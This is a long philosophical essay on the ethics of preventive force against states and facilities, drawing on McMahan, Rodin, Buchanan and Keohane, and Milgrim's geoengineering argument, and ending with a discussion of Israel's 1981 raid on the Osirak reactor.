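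The analogy between states and persons fits better where one ruler decides everything and his subordinates are too frightened to object. Nazi Germany was close to this, and it is Luban's main example of a state that others might justly have attacked early. This may partly explain why defenders of prevention so often choose dictatorships as examples.

States are also worse than individuals at keeping secrets. A person can keep his plans in his head, but a government cannot build and staff a large facility without telling hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. This helps foreign governments find out what a rival is building much more than it helps them find out why it is being built.

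### The people inside the facility

In the cellar case, the man you may hurt planned the murder himself, but a strike on a facility usually hits people other than the planners. McMahan thinks governments can seldom aim at the planners, because an attack on a country's political leaders would probably be counterproductive and would weaken a useful convention against assassination. Preventive force therefore falls mainly on soldiers who may not know of any plan. McMahan compares them to the boy with the dangerous genes. They would probably take part in an unjust attack if ordered to, but they have done nothing yet. Some would never take part, because they would have left the army by then.

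Treating a state as a person hides this problem. If the rival state is a single person, its guards and cleaners are parts of its body, and a man defending himself may hit any part of his attacker he can reach. By that reasoning, a state would be as free to bomb its attacker's schools as its barracks. McMahan (2004) objects on these grounds in *War as Self-Defense* that a theory treating the state as an individual agent cannot plausibly explain the requirement of discrimination.

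In traditional just war theory, people lose their immunity by posing a threat to others, so being a soldier is not enough to make someone a legitimate target. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, points out that an army that is at home, equipped only for defence and without plans for war poses no threat to anyone. He calls its members "military noncombatants". They would fight if someone attacked them, but so would many civilians, and if this counted as a threat, those civilians would be combatants too.

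McMahan argues that the traditional view has an odd consequence. If soldiers become legitimate targets only once they mobilise, an aggressor might make attacking them permissible by warning them first and waiting until they picked up their weapons. He thinks this would support critics who call just war theory a "quaint chivalric code".

The guards at the facility do not become liable to attack just because they would shoot at raiders. Walzer himself says that a thief who shoots a bank guard reaching for his gun cannot plead self-defence, because the thief had no right to rob the bank. Raiders who shoot the facility's guards are in the thief's position unless they already had a right to attack.

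If the rival's leaders are planning an unjust attack, the guards might be liable because they protect the people preparing it. McMahan imagines a government whose police are carrying out a genocide while its army is equipped only to defend the country. Rescuers might be justified in starting with a surprise attack on the army, which would otherwise fight to keep the government in power. He favours the explanation that the soldiers bear some responsibility for the genocide because they shield the killers. The guards at the facility also shield wrongdoers, but unlike the soldiers, who could hardly miss a genocide in their own country, they may not know what their leaders intend to do in three years' time.

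### Whether enlisting makes a soldier liable

McMahan rejects the idea that soldiers might be liable to preventive attack because they are disposed to obey an order to attack unjustly. He considers it far too permissive, since nearly all soldiers have been willing to go to war whether or not the war was just. Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s showed that most people are strongly disposed to harm others unjustly when someone they see as a legitimate authority tells them to. If that disposition were enough for liability, most people would be liable to preventive attack, which is absurd.

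McMahan takes enlistment more seriously, because a volunteer has at least done something. The volunteer has committed himself to obey later orders, which may include an order to join an unjust attack. His enlistment contributes to no unjust threat as long as the government plans no such attack, but once it begins to plan one, it has an army to use partly because he joined. McMahan finds it quite plausible that the soldier then shares responsibility for the threat, even without knowing about it, though he calls this assumption controversial.

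The assumption has the strange result that a volunteer could go from innocent to liable to attack within a day because of a cabinet meeting he knew nothing about. This is less strange if we think of enlistment as a gamble. Someone who lends a gun to a man he hardly knows bears some responsibility if the man later shoots somebody. Still, few people would say that the lender may be killed to prevent the shooting, unless he had good reason to expect it. Unlike a volunteer in a peaceful country's army, someone who joins an army with a long record of aggression has good reason to expect that it will attack again.

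If soldiers give up their protection by enlisting, as Hurka argues, then what they know about their government's plans is irrelevant. For McMahan, whether they lose that protection depends entirely on whether there is an unjust threat.

Conscripts have a stronger claim not to be attacked. McMahan thinks that those who know nothing of the plan bear very little responsibility, though one could say they share some by letting the army take them. If liability varies with responsibility, the proportionality requirement for attacking them is very stringent. Soldiers who will leave before the planned attack cannot be responsible for it at all.

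### Scientists, technicians and cleaners

McMahan's test of liability depends on what a person is responsible for rather than whether he wears a uniform, so it also applies to civilians. Suppose the twenty people killed in the raid are eight volunteer guards, four conscripts, two weapons designers, four technicians and two cleaners.

A designer who knows about the planned attack and works to make it possible is more like the man in the cellar than any guard is, because he is knowingly building the thing that will kill people. A designer who believes that his government wants only a deterrent is harder to judge. McMahan distinguishes soldiers who could not have known that their cause was unjust from those who could have found out and those who knew and fought anyway, and we can sort designers in the same way. He adds that ignorance and pressure can excuse a soldier for fighting in an unjust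 war but cannot make the fighting permissible. So a designer whose government deceived him may deserve no blame and still have contributed to a wrongful threat, but he would be much less responsible for it and so liable to much less harm.

The technicians who keep the power and cooling running contribute less, and most of them would do the same work in a hospital. The cleaners contribute almost nothing. So on the assumptions most favourable to the attacker, the eight volunteers and two designers might be liable to be killed. The government would need a lesser-evil justification for killing the other ten.

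The traditional theory gives nearly the opposite ranking. Guards are the obvious targets, at least once they have mobilised, and designers are protected as civilians. A night raid tends to kill the wrong people by McMahan's standard. Planners choose night because fewer people are at work, but the designers are then at home, and those left in the building are mostly guards and cleaners.

Killing the designers individually would spare the cleaners, but to judge whether each designer was liable, a foreign government would need to know what he had been told and what he believed. It will rarely know this about people whose work is secret, and a mistake would mean killing somebody who was not liable at all.

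### A bloodless invasion

A person who defends himself against a murderer protects his life, but it is less clear what a state protects when it defends itself. The philosopher David Rodin pressed this question in *War and Self-Defense* (2003) by considering aggression that threatens nobody's life.

Suppose an army seizes a thinly populated province and hurts no one, because no one resists. Most people think the victim may fight to get it back. But if national defence is only the defence of citizens' lives, it seems the victim may not, since everybody would have lived if it had given in. If national defence is instead the defence of the state's own "life", we need to know what that life is and why people may kill to preserve it. Rodin thinks there is no good answer. If a state is valuable because it keeps order, a competent invader could keep order too. It might instead be valuable because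 of its particular way of life, but some ways of life are cruel and oppressive. He concludes that there is no valid analogy between self-defence and national defence.

The end of a state is not much like a person's death. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, when it split into two countries without anyone having to die. A state can also survive an attack that kills a million of its citizens.

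This matters for prevention because governments often describe distant dangers as threats to the nation's survival. If a state were a person, such a threat would automatically be grave enough to justify killing. Without the analogy, the government has to say what would happen to people. If the facility will let the rival kill 100,000 of them, the danger is grave whether or not the state would survive. The danger is far less serious if the facility will only let the rival force its neighbours into bad trade agreements, even if their ministers call that a matter of survival.

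### Unequal states

If you may destroy my bomb, I may destroy yours in the same circumstances, because we are moral equals. Luban doubts whether states are equals in this way, which suggests that a government might claim a right to preventive force for itself and deny it to its rivals.

Some proposals would build such a difference into the rules. The political scientist Michael Doyle, for example, has drawn up standards for preventive war that discount any threat liberal states might pose to other liberal states. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018), a critical review of such proposals, cites Peter Sutch's objection that they give some states "special governance rights". Sutch thinks this would undermine the legal equality of states, which exists mainly to limit wars between them.

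A government that massacres its own citizens has a weaker claim to be left alone than one that protects them. But a cleaner who works for a dictatorship has as strong a claim not to be killed as one who works for a democracy. An attacker with a better constitution must therefore still apply McMahan's consistency test and consider whether it would accept the deaths of ten of its own guards, technicians and cleaners in a strike based on equally good evidence.

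### The reductive view

McMahan drops the analogy and asks instead what each individual is liable to. In *War as Self-Defense* he asks us to imagine one person defending himself, then two people defending themselves against a shared threat, then larger and better organised groups facing more complex threats, until the violence is large enough to count as war. We never have to introduce a new kind of person, the state, with its own right of self-defence. Rodin calls this the reductive strategy. McMahan accepts Rodin's case against the analogy but defends the reductive strategy against him.

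One of Rodin's objections is that the permission to kill in war goes beyond individual self-defence. In a defensive war, soldiers may kill enemies who are asleep or retreating, but an individual may not normally kill a sleeping man just because he will be dangerous tomorrow. McMahan answers with the example of a gang that breaks into a family's home, locks the family in and plans to kill them the next day. He argues that the family may kill the gang members in their sleep if that is the best way to survive. In his view, a soldier asleep in a country he has invaded is still engaged in an attack, just as McMahan is still writing his essay when he stops to make tea.

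This is a good answer, but it doesn't help a government that wants to strike first, because the gang has already broken in, whereas the guards asleep beside the facility are in their own country and have invaded nobody.

One of McMahan's two replies to the problem of the bloodless invasion uses Rodin's example of a thief who threatens to kill you unless you hand over a dollar. You may not kill someone to save a dollar. You could kick the thief's shin and try to knock the gun away, but if that fails he will probably shoot you. Because this moderate response is dangerous, your real choice is between paying him and killing him, and McMahan doubts that a thief can make paying your only permissible choice just by threatening you. He is not sure this argument succeeds.

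McMahan's other reply is that an invasion harms individuals even if nobody dies, because it takes away their control over their common life. One person's share in that life might not be worth killing for, but defending the shares of millions of people might justify killing some of the invaders. Resistance may also deter other aggressors. This reply is more persuasive, but McMahan also thinks that for some wrongs no number of victims can justify killing, so he has to show that losing political independence is more than a small loss repeated many times. It surely is when an occupation lasts for decades, but it might not be when a neighbouring state takes only an acre of land used as a rubbish dump.

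Rodin considers another objection decisive. Self-defence depends on a moral difference between attacker and victim, but traditional just war theory gives soldiers on both sides an equal right to kill. McMahan agrees that these two ideas are incompatible and rejects the traditional theory. In his view, soldiers who fight for an unjust cause may have excuses but are not justified in killing.

The reductive view is in some ways more restrictive than the analogy between states and persons. The leaders' guilt does not make everyone who works for them liable to attack, so a government can be correct about what the leaders are planning and still wrong some of the people it kills. A conscript who is not liable would also seem to keep his right to shoot back, which makes the raid look much less like stopping a murderer in his cellar.

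In other ways, McMahan's view is more permissive. A state's border has no rights of its own, so destroying a building that officials were using to prepare a massacre wrongs hardly anyone if the building is empty at the time. But McMahan cannot say that it wrongs no one, because if people have an interest in controlling their common life, a foreign raid on their territory harms that interest, though much less than an occupation would.

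### What follows from having no police

In the cellar case you could break in only because the police wouldn't come, which removed the usual reason for leaving the threat to them. States have no police to call, and a single veto can stop the Security Council from acting. A supporter of prevention could therefore accept Benbaji's account of the Charter but complain that the Charter gives states the limited rights of people who live under a sovereign without giving them a sovereign's protection.

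But the police also protect people from false accusations. If you report your neighbour for building a bomb, an officer can look in his cellar, find that he is brewing beer and go home. If the officer does find a bomb, a court will hear your neighbour's side. When there are no police, the frightened accuser investigates and judges the case himself. Suppose ten governments each believe that a rival is planning an attack, and only three of them are right. If all ten strike, they may prevent three attacks, but seven of the strikes will hit people who were planning no attack.

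Without police, states have more need for preventive force but are less fit to decide when to use it. I don't think these effects cancel out. A state that has to act as its own police should at least accept the limits placed on police. McMahan notes that the police may not use preventive force on your behalf either. They may try to deter the person who threatens you, restrain him in certain ways and prepare to defend you. They can also seize your neighbour's bomb because the law forbids him to have one, but a state's facility isn't comparable to contraband if building it broke no treaty. Police can also usually arrest a man without killing him, which an air force cannot do.

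### Review before and after a strike

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane have proposed a way to supply the missing judge without creating a world police force. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, would allow preventive force, whether a one-night raid or a war, only under the following procedure:

1. The government that wants to act enters into a contract with a diverse group of other states.
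2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to let an impartial body evaluate what it does.
3. If the Council blocks the action, the government may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own reviews.
4. Afterwards, the impartial body examines whether the government's claims were accurate and whether it acted proportionately. It also examines the claims of the states that opposed the action.
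5. Depending on the findings, either the states that acted or the states that opposed them face sanctions.

The feared wrong must also be very serious. According to Banta, it must be a planned act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights.

Because a powerful state might promise to pay compensation and then refuse, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit the money beforehand, as the United States and Iran arranged in the agreements that ended their hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member of the Council might also veto an unfavourable report. To prevent this, the Council could decide in advance to treat votes on the reviewers and their report as procedural, so that they would require nine votes and could not be vetoed. If the review vindicates the attackers, the states that stood aside might have to pay for reconstruction or help to keep the peace. Under Article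 51, by contrast, a state that has used force can report on itself and faces no penalty for a bad report.

They wrote within a year of the invasion of Iraq, when the United States had shown neither that Iraq possessed the weapons it had cited as the main reason for war nor that there had been good reason to believe so. Inspectors can check a claim about weapons after the fact, and a government that expects them to do so has a motive not to exaggerate.

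Claims about intentions are much harder to check than claims about a facility. After a raid, reviewers can establish what was in the building, but they may never learn whether the rival's leaders would have used it. A government that described the facility accurately could pass the review despite being quite wrong about the plan. The penalties also treat the state as if it were a person. If the review goes badly, taxpayers pay, including those who opposed the raid, while the ministers who ordered it may have retired.

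### Objections to the proposal

The philosopher Steven Lee (2005) objects in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* that no procedure can replace an account of liability. Anyone who defends preventive force must show how a target could be liable to attack for aggression that is only expected, and he thinks Buchanan and Keohane do not. Even if a committee established that a five-year-old had dangerous genes, that would not make him liable to anything.

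Buchanan has since given a fuller answer. According to Banta, he regards preventive war as self-defence when it is directed against people who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". This is close to McMahan's view that someone can be responsible for a threat before he attacks, and if reviewers enforced it, they would be judging liability as well as evidence. But it applies most clearly to leaders. Buchanan argues that many of the soldiers killed in a preventive war would also be legitimate targets, especially if they had a chance to surrender first. The legal philosopher Matthew Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, is not fully persuaded, and is more disturbed that Buchanan gives no careful attention to civilian deaths. Lister thinks such deaths are all but inevitable even in "pinpoint" attacks, and argues that we can be much surer of them than of the need for a preventive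 attack.

Lister also doubts that the procedure would produce good evidence. He compares arguments for preventive war with arguments for torture that assume we know the prisoner has hidden a bomb. A state considering war has reasons to get the answer wrong and to withhold some of its intelligence, and a group can reason as badly as an individual. Buchanan suggests excluding states with recent records of serious human rights violations, but Lister replies that this would exclude nearly every state likely to use the procedure, including the United States. According to Banta, Buchanan generally answers such doubts by saying that his critics take existing incentives for granted and that the reviews might change them. This is possible, but nobody can test it until the institutions exist.

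The incentives may also turn a small operation into a large one. The legal scholar Harold Koh, whom Banta quotes, argues that someone who is sure another person plans to kill him has no reason to respond proportionately and will do best to use maximum force. A government that expects retaliation for bombing the facility might likewise decide to bomb the rival's airfields on the same night. The later review of proportionality would give it some reason not to, provided it feared the reviewers more than the retaliation.

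Other critics ask who would make powerful states obey. The historian of political thought Richard Tuck argues that the scheme would bind nobody without something close to a world sovereign. Buchanan replies that powerful states have reason to take part because they need credibility and allies, and weaker states have reason to because they want to restrain powerful ones. Luban agrees with trying to build such institutions, and his main objection is that they do not exist. Shue, who is otherwise critical, thinks the reviews could do much to reduce the mutual fear of surprise attack.

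The coalition of democracies is the most doubtful part of the proposal. Brookings' *Preventive war a useful tool* suggests something similar, arguing that elected governments acting together have more legitimacy than any one of them alone, and that a government should think again if it cannot convince its democratic peers. That last point is a sensible reason to consult other democracies, but it doesn't justify ignoring a veto. In a note, Buchanan and Keohane themselves quote the political scientist Inis Claude's comparison of the veto to a fuse, which disables the Council for safety when great powers are in sharp conflict. A strike that Russia or China had tried to block could start a war between great powers. Buchanan and Keohane later turned against using such a coalition to authorise humanitarian intervention, partly because Russia and China would see it as a threat.

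It is also unclear what standard the reviewers would apply. John Lango observes that Buchanan and Keohane include traditional just war principles in their framework without considering how to formulate them. This is a serious gap for limited force, because a reviewer who followed Brunstetter and Braun and one who followed McMahan could agree on every fact about a raid and still disagree about whether it had a just cause.

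Banta's own objection is that the proposal neglects what happens after a war. Buchanan and Doyle accept that prevention will often require regime change, yet they say little about how a defeated population will react to an attack over something its government had not yet done. Banta imagines that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had gone through the proposed procedures, and concludes that they would not have done enough to limit the harm that followed. A raid that leaves the government in place avoids an occupation and most of these harms, but the people who planned the attack it was meant to prevent stay in office and now have a grievance.

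Having to argue the case in public takes away the surprise of a small raid, which hardly matters for an invasion because nobody can prepare one in secret anyway. If a government spends a month presenting its evidence to the Security Council, the rival could use that month to put air defences around the facility, move the equipment elsewhere, or send the technicians and cleaners home. If the target is too large to move and hard to defend, a public warning might save six of the twenty lives with little disadvantage to the attacker. If the equipment fits into a few lorries, the raiders may destroy an empty building.

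## Programmes that endanger others without a plan to attack

McMahan thinks a present offence, a plan or an intention can make someone liable before an attack happens, and in all three cases the feared attack is unjust. Some dangerous programmes involve no attack. Suppose a government runs a laboratory that studies a highly transmissible pathogen to design vaccines. Nobody there wants anyone to fall ill, but the ventilation is old, and engineers put the chance of a leak at one in 500 each year. A leak would kill about a million people, most of them abroad, so the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year.

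The standard account hardly covers this laboratory. Under the legalist paradigm, aggression is the use or imminent threat of force, and a leak is neither. Walzer's "sufficient threat" requires a manifest intent to injure, and Luban's exception requires a militaristic state with a record of violence. A developer who lost control of an AI system he never meant as a weapon would not meet these tests either.

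A neighbouring government might still defend a strike on the laboratory. It might say that the people who run the laboratory are liable because they wrongfully endanger others. It might concede that nobody is liable but call the strike the lesser evil. Or it might promise to destroy only equipment.

### The conscientious driver

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, imagines a driver who maintains his car well and always drives carefully. A freak event sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car and killing him. The driver is not at fault, but McMahan thinks he is liable to be killed. He chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others, and the pedestrian imposed no comparable risk on him. McMahan admits that this difference is slight. But the two cannot share the harm,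 so he thinks it fair that the driver should bear it. If she could save herself in a way that left both of them with minor injuries, she might have to accept her share.

On this view, liability requires foreseeable danger, but not hostility or even carelessness. In another of McMahan's cases, a villain secretly wires a man's phone to a bomb, so that pressing "send" will kill you. Unlike growing a deadly pathogen, making a phone call is not the kind of act that endangers anyone, so the man is not liable.

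Liability also requires the right kind of causal connection to the harm. A murderer's mother is not liable for having had a child, but an official whose specious arguments made torture legal may be liable for what the torturer does. A minister who refused to pay for new laboratory ventilation could therefore be responsible for a leak, even if they never entered the laboratory.

So far the laboratory's staff and its minister seem comparable to the driver, but he becomes liable only when his car is heading for the pedestrian. She would not have been justified in blowing it up in his garage that morning. McMahan imagines two drivers who impose the same risk on everyone around them. If one car goes out of control and threatens the other driver, only the driver of that car is liable. He concludes that to be liable, a person must not only impose a risk but also be causally responsible for an actual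 unjust threat.

This is a serious obstacle to an early strike. Over ten years, a laboratory's chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent. If there were a hundred such laboratories, about 98 would get through the decade without a leak. A government that bombed one of those 98 would kill people who were never going to harm anybody. The government could not wait to find out which laboratories would leak, because the pathogen might cross several borders before anyone noticed.

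McMahan's work on preventive war is more favourable to the attacker. He writes that a country can become liable by "wrongfully imposing a risk of unjust attack", and that an enemy who merely intends to kill you is already responsible for the increased risk to your life. Stressing the word "wrongfully" may reconcile the two positions. Your enemy has no right to raise your risk of death at all, whereas the careful driver is doing what nearly everyone may do. On this reading, the laboratory's staff could be liable before a leak, but only if imposing the risk is itself wrong.

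### Which risks are wrongful

Every state imposes some risk on foreigners, through its aircraft, its dams and its travellers. McMahan considers the objection that even going out in public can endanger others, since a person may have flu without symptoms and pass it to a baby, who dies. It would be absurd if people became liable to attack just by living normally.

The size of the risk matters, and 2,000 expected deaths a year is a great many. But size alone is a poor test, because a country of a billion people will usually endanger more foreigners than a country of a million, even if both are equally careful.

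How much care the state takes is a better guide. Suppose new ventilation would reduce the chance of a leak from one in 500 to one in 50,000. Expected deaths would fall from 2,000 a year to 20, so nearly all the present danger comes from the refusal to install it. The remaining risk is like the risk a careful driver imposes. A minister who has read the engineers' report and done nothing is reckless, and on McMahan's account culpability increases liability.

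A broken agreement can also make a risk wrongful. If the government had promised to replace the ventilation and admit inspectors, and then locked them out, its neighbours would have a complaint even before a leak, much as Iraq's neighbours would have had if Iraq had kept banned weapons after its ceasefire. But a state does not gain a right to endanger people by never signing an agreement, since careless governments would then do best to make no promises.

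It also seems to matter who benefits. McMahan compares his driver with an ambulance driver on the way to an accident, whom many people would be reluctant to call liable. He finds no principled place to draw the line between them, because there are intermediate cases, such as people driving a child to the doctor or a sick dog to the vet. And once the ambulance is out of control, its good purpose does not justify killing a pedestrian. Purpose matters more when people are still deciding whether to take the risk. Foreigners get something in return for the danger if the laboratory shares its vaccines with everyone, but if it sells them only at home, they face most of the danger and get nothing.

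Those foreigners have not consented to the risk either. The technicians accepted a risk to themselves when they took the job, but nobody could obtain the agreement of everyone a pathogen might reach, and a rule that required it would prohibit even the safest laboratory. It is more reasonable to require that other governments have some say in the safety rules and follow the same rules themselves. A neighbouring state with an equally leaky laboratory has little ground for complaint, because it imposes a similar risk in return.

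If the laboratory fails on all these points, the risk it imposes is surely wrongful, but that does not settle what may be done to the people responsible. The police may take a drunk driver's keys before he has hit anyone, but a one-in-500 chance that he will kill somebody does not permit them to shoot him. The million possible deaths from a leak may justify harsher measures than the one death the drunk might cause. But the minister and the director are the people most responsible, and a night raid would probably miss them.

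### Force as the lesser evil

If the people in the building are not liable, the neighbour needs a lesser-evil justification for killing them. McMahan (2018) holds that a person defending himself or someone else cannot normally justify killing an innocent bystander this way, except perhaps when the bystander would soon die anyway.

At first, a raid on the laboratory seems to prevent easily enough harm to qualify. If it killed twenty people and closed the laboratory for ten years, it would prevent nearly 20,000 expected deaths, or almost 1,000 for each person killed.

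But the result depends heavily on what happens after the raid. If the government rebuilds within two years, the raid prevents only about 4,000 expected deaths. If bombing the building has a 2 per cent chance of releasing the pathogen, that risk alone cancels the ten-year benefit. The neighbour must also account for the lives the vaccines would have saved and the possibility of war. McMahan notes that Israel had to bomb Osirak before the reactor became active, since a later attack would have caused a catastrophic release of radioactive material. Similarly, the safest time to bomb the laboratory is before the pathogen arrives, when the danger is hardest to prove.

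A lesser-evil justification also affects what the victims may do. McMahan imagines a bomber pilot in a just war whose attack on a military facility will kill innocent civilians just across the border in a neutral country. Their deaths are a proportionate side effect, so the attack is justified. McMahan thinks the civilians, who have an anti-aircraft gun, may shoot the pilot down because he would otherwise wrong them. He also thinks the pilot may kill them first, because he is not liable to be killed either. Disinterested outsiders may not help either side.

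If the raid on the laboratory is only the lesser evil, the laboratory's innocent guards are in much the same position as those civilians, and may fire at the raiders even if the raid is justified. By contrast, McMahan says that people may not defend themselves against harm to which they are liable. A government that relies on a lesser-evil justification should therefore expect resistance that it cannot condemn, and should not ask neutral states to join the raid.

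The neighbour would also owe compensation for a raid, as society would owe the boy with the dangerous genes. This duty affects whether a raid is necessary. Suppose the neighbour would owe $300 million to the bereaved families and the laboratory's owners, and new ventilation would cost $30 million. If it is prepared to pay that compensation after a raid, it should first offer to pay for the ventilation. If the minister refused the offer, the case for force would be stronger and the minister would be more responsible for the danger.

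### Destroying only the equipment

The neighbour could avoid many of these problems by sending saboteurs to wreck the machines for growing the pathogen before any samples arrive. If all goes well, nobody is hurt, so the sabotage is much easier to justify on grounds of liability. If the pedestrian could stop the car by puncturing its tyres, hardly anyone would think she wronged the driver, however careful he had been. A government that imposes a wrongful risk may likewise be liable to lose the machines that create it, even if nobody in the building is liable to be killed.

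McMahan considers it important that the Osirak raid had no human targets. He writes that Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers building the plant were absent, and that the raid caused no casualties. Other accounts report deaths on the ground. Even a government that intends to hit only equipment relies on a prediction of where people will be. If there is a 5 per cent chance that two night guards will die, the saboteurs must justify imposing that risk, just as the laboratory must justify the risk it imposes on foreigners.

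People may also depend on the equipment. If it also tests samples for local hospitals, destroying it could kill patients who never go near the building. These deaths would be less visible than the guards' but would count in the same way.

Sabotage from abroad would still violate the country's sovereignty, because it would override whatever decision the country has made about its laboratory. A people's interest in governing itself is strongest when a decision mainly affects the people who made it, and much weaker when most of those who would die in a leak live elsewhere and had no vote. Even so, a foreign government that wrecked the machines would have to show that it had tried to get the ventilation replaced and that its sabotage was unlikely to start a war.

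### Geoengineering as self-defence

The fullest attempt to apply just war theory to an unintended danger is Milgrim's (2026) University of Washington dissertation, *Geoengineering as Defensive War*. Milgrim argues that climate change either is an unjust war or resembles one closely enough for just war theory to apply. In this account, low-emitting states that may lose their territory to the sea, such as Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives, are defending themselves against high-emitting states such as the United States and China.

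Their weapon would be stratospheric sulphate injection, which spreads particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and cooled the Earth by about half a degree over the following year. Sulphate injection is relatively cheap and could take effect within years, so a small group of states might attempt it alone. But it would alter the weather everywhere and might worsen droughts in some regions. Milgrim therefore counts its unilateral use as an act of war, which needs a just cause.

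He finds that cause in "culpable endangerment". The high emitters know what their emissions do and continue anyway, though they do not want to drown anyone. He builds on Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl, who compare climate change to a state's slow poisoning of a river that flows into its neighbour. The neighbour need not wait until the water is lethal. Fruh and Hedahl deny that acting sooner would be preventive force, because the harm has already begun. The sea at one measuring station in Tuvalu rose by about 4 millimetres a year between 1977 and 2022.

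Unlike a poisoned river, which does some damage every day, a laboratory that has not leaked has done none. Milgrim's argument therefore supports a strike on the laboratory only if a wrongful risk can be a just cause before any harm occurs. He cites McMahan's 2005 article for the claim that people may defend themselves against someone who creates a danger through recklessness or negligence. The driver in McMahan's example is neither reckless nor negligent, so the article supports liability even without fault. However, it does so only once there is an actual threat.

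Responsibility for climate change is also harder to assign than responsibility for a single building. India is the third-largest emitter in total, but its emissions per person are in the bottom quarter, and it suffers badly from drought and flooding. Milgrim treats India as an unclear case between the high emitters and the vulnerable states.

Sulphate injection also leaves the source of the danger untouched. The equivalent response to the laboratory would be releasing a self-spreading vaccine that protected the neighbour's own people but made some people in other countries ill. Milgrim discusses an objection by Patrick Taylor Smith, who contrasts two ways of surviving an assassin. You might shoot him and accidentally kill the person next door through the wall, or swap the numbers on your doors so that he kills that person instead. Smith thinks geoengineering is more like swapping the numbers.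 Milgrim accepts that it redirects harm and that a state would have to justify doing so.

### Duties to citizens and harm to strangers

This makes proportionality the main difficulty. McMahan holds that if a victim can save her life only by killing five bystanders as a side effect, she must let herself be killed. Milgrim recognises that this limit would forbid sulphate injection, which might harm millions of people to save a small island nation. He replies that it is a mistake to infer what states may do from what individuals may do.

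Milgrim's reason is that a state has a duty to put its own citizens first, while an individual is only permitted to put himself first. We admire someone who dies pushing a stranger out of traffic, but we would condemn a government that let its own citizens starve by sending all its food to a starving neighbour. Milgrim compares the state to a parent or a company's managers, who must put their own children or shareholders first. He adds that a threatened state has no higher authority to protect it.

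A state has a duty to favour its citizens, but this does not show that it may do more harm to outsiders. A bodyguard has a duty to protect his client, but he may not shoot through five bystanders to do it. Milgrim partly concedes this, saying that a parent may save his own child before someone else's but may not use another child as a shield, and that a state's duty to its citizens does not by itself settle what is proportionate. He replies that the harm from sulphate injection would be a side effect, so the state would not be using anyone as a shield. But McMahan's five bystanders also die as a side effect, so this reply does not distinguish the two cases.

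Milgrim also appeals to Walzer's claim that nobody can make a people's self-defence "morally impossible". Walzer was writing about militants who fire rockets from apartment buildings. He thinks they are responsible for many of the civilians killed in the response. Milgrim extends this to the high emitters, who have left the islands with no proportionate defence. This may show who is to blame for a drought caused by sulphate injection, but it does not explain why a farmer in a third country, who emitted almost nothing, should lose his crops.

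### Milgrim's proposed repairs

Milgrim thinks the theory of just cause also needs revising, because innocent states may have to defend themselves in incompatible ways. One island might need sulphate injection while another needs marine cloud brightening, which makes clouds reflect more sunlight, and each method might stop the other from working. He compares the islands to two people trapped in connected wells, each with a valve that would save him and drown the other. The owner, whose negligence trapped them, is safe. If each victim has his own right of self-defence, the theory permits both to open their valves, and both will probably drown.

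Milgrim proposes a cooperative model in which states facing the same danger must coordinate their defence. Whether a state has a just cause would then depend partly on how its action would affect the other victims. So Milgrim, like Steinhoff, includes part of proportionality in just cause, but one could accept the duty to coordinate and still keep just cause and proportionality separate.

Milgrim proposes a tiered proportionality test that accounts for long-term environmental effects and adds a category to McMahan's narrow and wide proportionality. He would allow a state whose survival is threatened to use sulphate injection only as a last resort, after consulting others and under open international oversight, and would require it to make amends to those it harmed. He also wants an international body with real authority over geoengineering.

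These conditions are sensible, but they fit awkwardly with Milgrim's argument for letting states do more harm than individuals may, which relies partly on states having no authority above them. A threatened island could appeal to the new body if it had real power, and would then have less claim to act alone. But without that power, the body might be unable to give the island the oversight he requires.

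The duty to consult is easier to apply to the laboratory, because the neighbour is unlikely to be the only country in danger. If bombing the building might spread the pathogen to a third country, that country has as much reason to fear the raid as the leak. Its government should have a say before any raid, and might prefer to help pay for the laboratory's ventilation instead.

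## What strikes on nuclear programmes show

Governments have occasionally bombed and sabotaged nuclear facilities that they expected to endanger them one day. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief from International Security, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counts arguably three precise attacks: the sabotage of a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942–43, Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981, and its raid on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. The Norwegian saboteurs were resisting an invader, so they had a just cause whatever they thought about prevention. Osirak is a much better test of whether prevention can provide one. McMahan defends that raid, and Iraqi scientists have since described the programme that Israel feared.

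### What Israel knew about Osirak

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1975 it agreed to buy a research reactor from France. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that Iraq had first asked for a different type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused to supply it.

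Israel had good reason to be suspicious. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Israel asked France to stop helping Iraq. In 1979 its agents blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment from France, and they may also have murdered three engineers working for Iraq. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, but did little damage.

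Experts disagreed about how fast the reactor could produce plutonium. The most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, and Iraq might not have managed so small a design. On the annual estimates that Reiter collects, the shortest times for producing 5 kilograms would be:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---:|---:|
| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
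| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical, estimating that a single warhead would most likely take ten to thirty years. It assumed that Iraq would evade every inspection, which would have been hard because French technicians worked at the reactor all the time. Reiter reports that Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Iraq would also have used far more fuel than normal research required, and France supplied that fuel.

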